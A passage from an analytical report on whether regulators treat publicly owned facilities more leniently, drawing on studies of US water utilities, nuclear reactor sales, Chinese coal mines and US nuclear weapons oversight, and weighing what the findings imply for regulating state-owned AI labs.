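| Regulator takes formal action against a violating water utility | 3 points less likely | No |

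Public power plants and hospitals break air-quality rules slightly more often than similar private ones. If 11 of every 100 private facilities broke a rule in a given year, about 12 of every 100 public ones would.

The largest gap is in monitoring violations, which happen when a utility takes too few water samples, analyses them badly or reports a problem late. A well-run utility can commit a health violation because its river is dirty, but its managers control monitoring almost entirely. This result is also the most relevant to AI, since California's and New York's frontier laws are mostly about procedure and reporting too.

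The evidence that regulators go easier on public bodies is weaker, because only the result on fines is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro argue that the result for water utilities is still meaningful, since their records cover nearly every large utility in the country. Complete records rule out an unlucky sample, but chance also affects which violations happen and which an official pursues, so a difference of 3 points could still be due to chance.

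Most of the public facilities belonged to cities and counties. Only 15 of the 346 public power plants were federal, so the study is weak evidence of how a national government would treat its own AI project. Public ownership also isn't random, since a city may run a hospital or waterworks that no company wanted. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution to the analysis, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water utilities by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its figures broadly match their own.

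Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, found that public bodies were also more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act, and made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach. That share overstates the difference between public and private compliance, because cities own most of the country's large sewage plants.

### Why a regulator might go easier on a public body

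Konisky and Teodoro assume that an operator obeys a rule if it would be worse off breaking it, and that a regulator punishes a violation if it would be worse off tolerating it. They argue that public ownership changes both calculations.

When a safety rule requires a new filter, a company can usually pass the cost on to its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade elected officials to raise water bills, which voters dislike. The city also has less to lose by breaking the rule, because its waterworks has no competitors or shareholders. Public bodies are also more likely than companies to win if they appeal to a court or legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned power company, lost a series of court cases over the environmental harm from its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

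The regulator gains little by fining a city, because the money comes from the same public the regulator is supposed to protect. It can't close the only waterworks in town. Its officials may rely on the agency they are inspecting or think of its managers as fellow public servants. A legislature may also overturn the penalty.

The study measured violations and penalties, not officials' reasons, so other explanations are possible. For example, public bodies might have less money or harder jobs. The study calls for case studies of how regulators make these decisions. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Konisky has said that privatization could be a solution but is "not the only solution", and that governments could instead give public agencies stronger incentives and more help to comply, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with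 environmental regulations* (2015).

### Nuclear reactors that changed hands

Comparing a plant before and after a sale avoids some of the problems of comparing different plants. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers, which had to compete on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

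*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same period at reactors that weren't sold. The sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced unplanned changes in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Other researchers found that the sold reactors also produced much more electricity.

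Hausman suggests that the new owners took more care because an outage cost them a lot of money, while a utility with regulated prices could often recover its costs. This incentive works only if a strict regulator can shut down an unsafe plant. An owner who expected to close a reactor soon might still skip repairs. Records of small incidents also can't directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in Hausman's data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The sales probably didn't reduce reactor safety in any way that shows up in the records, but it is unclear whether they improved it.

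The study also doesn't isolate the effect of state ownership. New York's state power authority sold two reactors, but most of the other sellers were private companies, so the main change was in how a reactor's owner made money. The equivalent question for an AI lab is whether an accident would cost it money. A power company loses revenue as soon as its reactor stops, but a lab whose model helped a stranger make a weapon might keep selling the model unless a court or regulator intervened.

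### Chinese coal mines

In China, state-owned coal mines had a far better safety record than small township mines. Wang reports in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* that township mines had almost ten times as many deaths per million tons of coal. In the 1990s, 4,000 to 5,000 miners died in township mines every year, about three-quarters of all deaths in the industry.

Ownership probably explains only part of this gap. Township mines were mostly tiny, and many were illegal. Farmers with little training often dug the coal with basic tools, so each ton took more workers and exposed more people to danger. Until 1999, the national mine inspection system covered only state mines. The "township" category also included mines owned by villages and townships, so the comparison isn't simply between public and private owners.

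Local officials were supposed to make these small mines safe, but their governments depended on the mines for jobs and taxes. Some officials secretly sat on the mines' boards or took kickbacks. The conflict of interest that critics fear at a state-owned AI lab therefore also arose at private mines.

China's state mines became less careful when they had to make a profit. In the early 1980s the government gave them 1.15 billion yuan for safety equipment, and their death rate fell. The government stopped this funding in 1988 and later let the market set the price of coal. Between 1996 and 2000, state mines were supposed to spend 840 million yuan a year to improve ventilation and prevent disasters such as gas explosions, but they spent less than half that. Their death rate had mostly stopped falling by then, although the state still owned them. A state AI company that plans to sell shares to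 investors, as Humain does, could come under similar pressure.

For decades, China's mine inspectors worked for the same ministries that were trying to produce more coal. Even with this conflict of interest, they seem to have been much better than no inspectors. Wang found that death rates fell when the inspection system was working. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrial growth, the government abolished the system as an obstacle to production. Deaths at state mines rose from about 700 a year in the early and mid-1950s to more than 6,000 in 1960. Output also rose, but proportionally much less.

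In 2000 China set up a mine-safety administration with no responsibility for production. Its head office appointed and paid the inspectors, so local governments could no longer threaten their jobs. Deaths across the coal industry fell from 5.86 per million tons in 2000 to 3.08 in 2004. Wright (2021), in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record*, thinks the official figures almost certainly reflect real progress since 2003, and attributes much of the speed of that progress to government policy. But China was also getting richer, its labour market was changing, and the government had closed more than 50,000 small mines between 1997 and 2001. These other changes make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new inspectors.

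### Protection without ownership

A company can have political protection even if the state owns none of it. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied listed Chinese companies from 2008 to 2013 and called a company connected if one of its top executives had held a senior government post. Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at the others, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. In Fisman and Wang's preferred comparison, the rate at connected companies was two to three times as high, and controlling for state ownership did not change the result.

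The difference in deaths also appeared within the same company when a connected executive arrived or left. Fisman and Wang found no public report of a major safety audit at any connected company, compared with a rate of just under 5 percent at similar unconnected ones. Companies don't choose executives at random, so the study can't prove that connections caused the deaths. But the lack of reported audits and the loss of the companies' advantage after a fatal accident suggest that inspectors left them alone until someone died.

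Some provinces began to promote officials only if their area met its safety targets. In those provinces, death rates fell mainly at connected companies. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that a government can reduce favouritism without selling its shares or banning former officials from company jobs. An AI regulator would need a different target, though, because serious AI accidents are so rare that a careless official could go years without one.

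### The Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons plants

The US government has changed how it polices its own nuclear work several times. Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over as regulator, Congress gave the AEC three jobs in 1954: to continue the weapons programme, promote private nuclear power and protect the public from radiation. NRC's *History* describes how the AEC tried to write rules that would keep people safe without holding back the new industry.

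The commission first tried to separate these jobs internally, putting regulation under its own director in 1961 and moving the regulatory staff to a different location in 1963. But the same five commissioners still ran everything, and in 1973 the commission asked Congress for a legal separation. President Ford signed the law on 11 October 1974, and the NRC opened the following January. Wellock and Boyle (2025), historians at the NRC and the Department of Energy, record that a second new agency took over the commission's other work and became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

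Some of the old attitudes survived the split. In 1979, a reactor at the privately owned Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated the accident and found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, which had inherited its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission.

The NRC also had no general authority over the nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department both ran them and regulated their nuclear safety, often in secret. In December 1949 the Hanford site deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military test, and people nearby didn't find out until 1986. Davies and Probst call the Energy Department's nuclear sites the country's worst hazardous-waste problem. Self-regulation is only part of the reason, since much of the waste dates from the early Cold War, when private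 industry also handled waste carelessly.

In 1988, amid growing concern about defense nuclear plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Its legal mission is to advise the Energy Secretary in the secretary's role as "operator and regulator" of the plants (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Congress added an independent adviser but left the secretary in both roles. The board can hold hearings, demand documents and publish its recommendations. The secretary has to respond to them publicly but can reject them, and the board can't fine or close a plant.

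The board also depends on the president and the Senate to fill its five seats. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reported that the board had two members left in August 2025, one fewer than it needed to make formal decisions. When the acting chairman's term ended that October, one member remained. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations by January 2026 unless it got new members.

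The nuclear board's technical staff kept working, and their work included a review of the plutonium facility at Los Alamos, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The departing chairman also let senior staff demand reports from the Energy Department, Exchange Monitor reported. But staff can't replace the board's formal votes. The board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national AI project would have a real veto, but a president could also weaken it by leaving seats empty. Congress could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors arrive, but in 2019 it barred the nuclear board's members from doing so in most cases.

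The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's remaining member, Patricia Lee, had spent two decades in leadership roles at Savannah River National Laboratory, which the Energy Department owns, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Few people learn to judge the safety of plutonium plants without working for the government that runs them, and the same could become true of classified AI.

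### Ohio's attempt to fine the Energy Department

States had some power over pollution from the weapons plants, though they couldn't regulate nuclear safety there. Ohio sued the Energy Department over waste from a uranium plant at Fernald, near Cincinnati. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't collect fines for past violations of the federal clean-water and hazardous-waste laws, because Congress had not clearly made federal agencies liable for them. A court could still order the department to stop polluting and fine it if it disobeyed.

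Congress responded later that year with the Federal Facility Compliance Act. The act made federal sites liable for fines under the hazardous-waste law and confirmed that the Environmental Protection Agency could issue orders against other federal agencies under that law. It didn't change the Clean Water Act, so the Supreme Court's ruling on that law still stood.

A fine lets a state formally declare that a federal agency broke the law, and the agency has to explain the expense to its superiors and to Congress, even though taxpayers pay it. The state official who imposes the fine also doesn't work for the president. In 2020 Washington State fined the Energy Department about $1 million for restricting access to data that the state needed to oversee the clean-up at Hanford. If Congress ever created a federal AI lab, it could similarly let states fine the lab for missing incident reports.

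### What carries over to AI labs

The problem with fines carries over most directly to state-owned AI labs. If Congress turned OpenAI into an agency and let CAISI fine it, the money would move from one federal account to another. Managers would probably care more about losing their jobs or their authority to train the next model than about the fine. The problem is smaller when the regulator and the owner belong to different countries. The European Commission has no duty to protect Saudi taxpayers, so it would have less reason to spare Humain a fine, although it might worry about relations with Saudi Arabia.

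Governments can also depend on AI labs, even private contractors, the way a town depends on its only waterworks. While the Pentagon had no other language model for classified work, it could not easily switch off Claude. A state-backed lab may also find it easier to get an exemption from lawmakers, as Empire AI did in New York.

Secrecy could be a greater problem for AI than it was at Hanford. Scientists were later able to use weather records and production data to estimate how much radioactive iodine had reached people's homes. If a classified model gave bad advice during a military operation, the only evidence might be in logs that the military controlled or had deleted.

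The comparison with water and air pollution is weaker when it comes to measurement. A laboratory can measure the lead in a glass of water and compare it with a legal limit. Konisky and Teodoro assume in their theory that the regulator knows exactly who has broken the rules. With AI, competent evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. An official who wanted to protect a state lab might be able to decide from an unclear test result that there had been no violation, instead of having to ignore a known one. Outsiders would then have trouble telling favouritism from an honest difference of opinion.

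AI has no long record of accidents. Konisky and Teodoro had data on thousands of facilities, and Hausman had years of records from about a hundred reactors whose basic design hardly changed. There are only about five frontier labs, and they replace their best models within months. If state labs were 20 percent more likely to break a serious safety rule, researchers might need decades to notice. A lab could also consistently file reports on time and still release a model that caused a disaster.

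The financial differences between public and private utilities might not carry over to AI labs. A city waterworks may break rules because it can't afford new equipment, while a national AI project with military backing would probably have plenty of money. Private water companies usually have a local monopoly and can pass the cost of safety on to their customers. Private AI labs have rivals, so they could have a stronger reason to skimp on safety than the private utilities in the American study did, and a state lab might compare better with them than public utilities did with private ones. That advantage would shrink if the government told its lab to make a profit or beat foreign competitors, as the state mines' advantage did in China when they had to compete.
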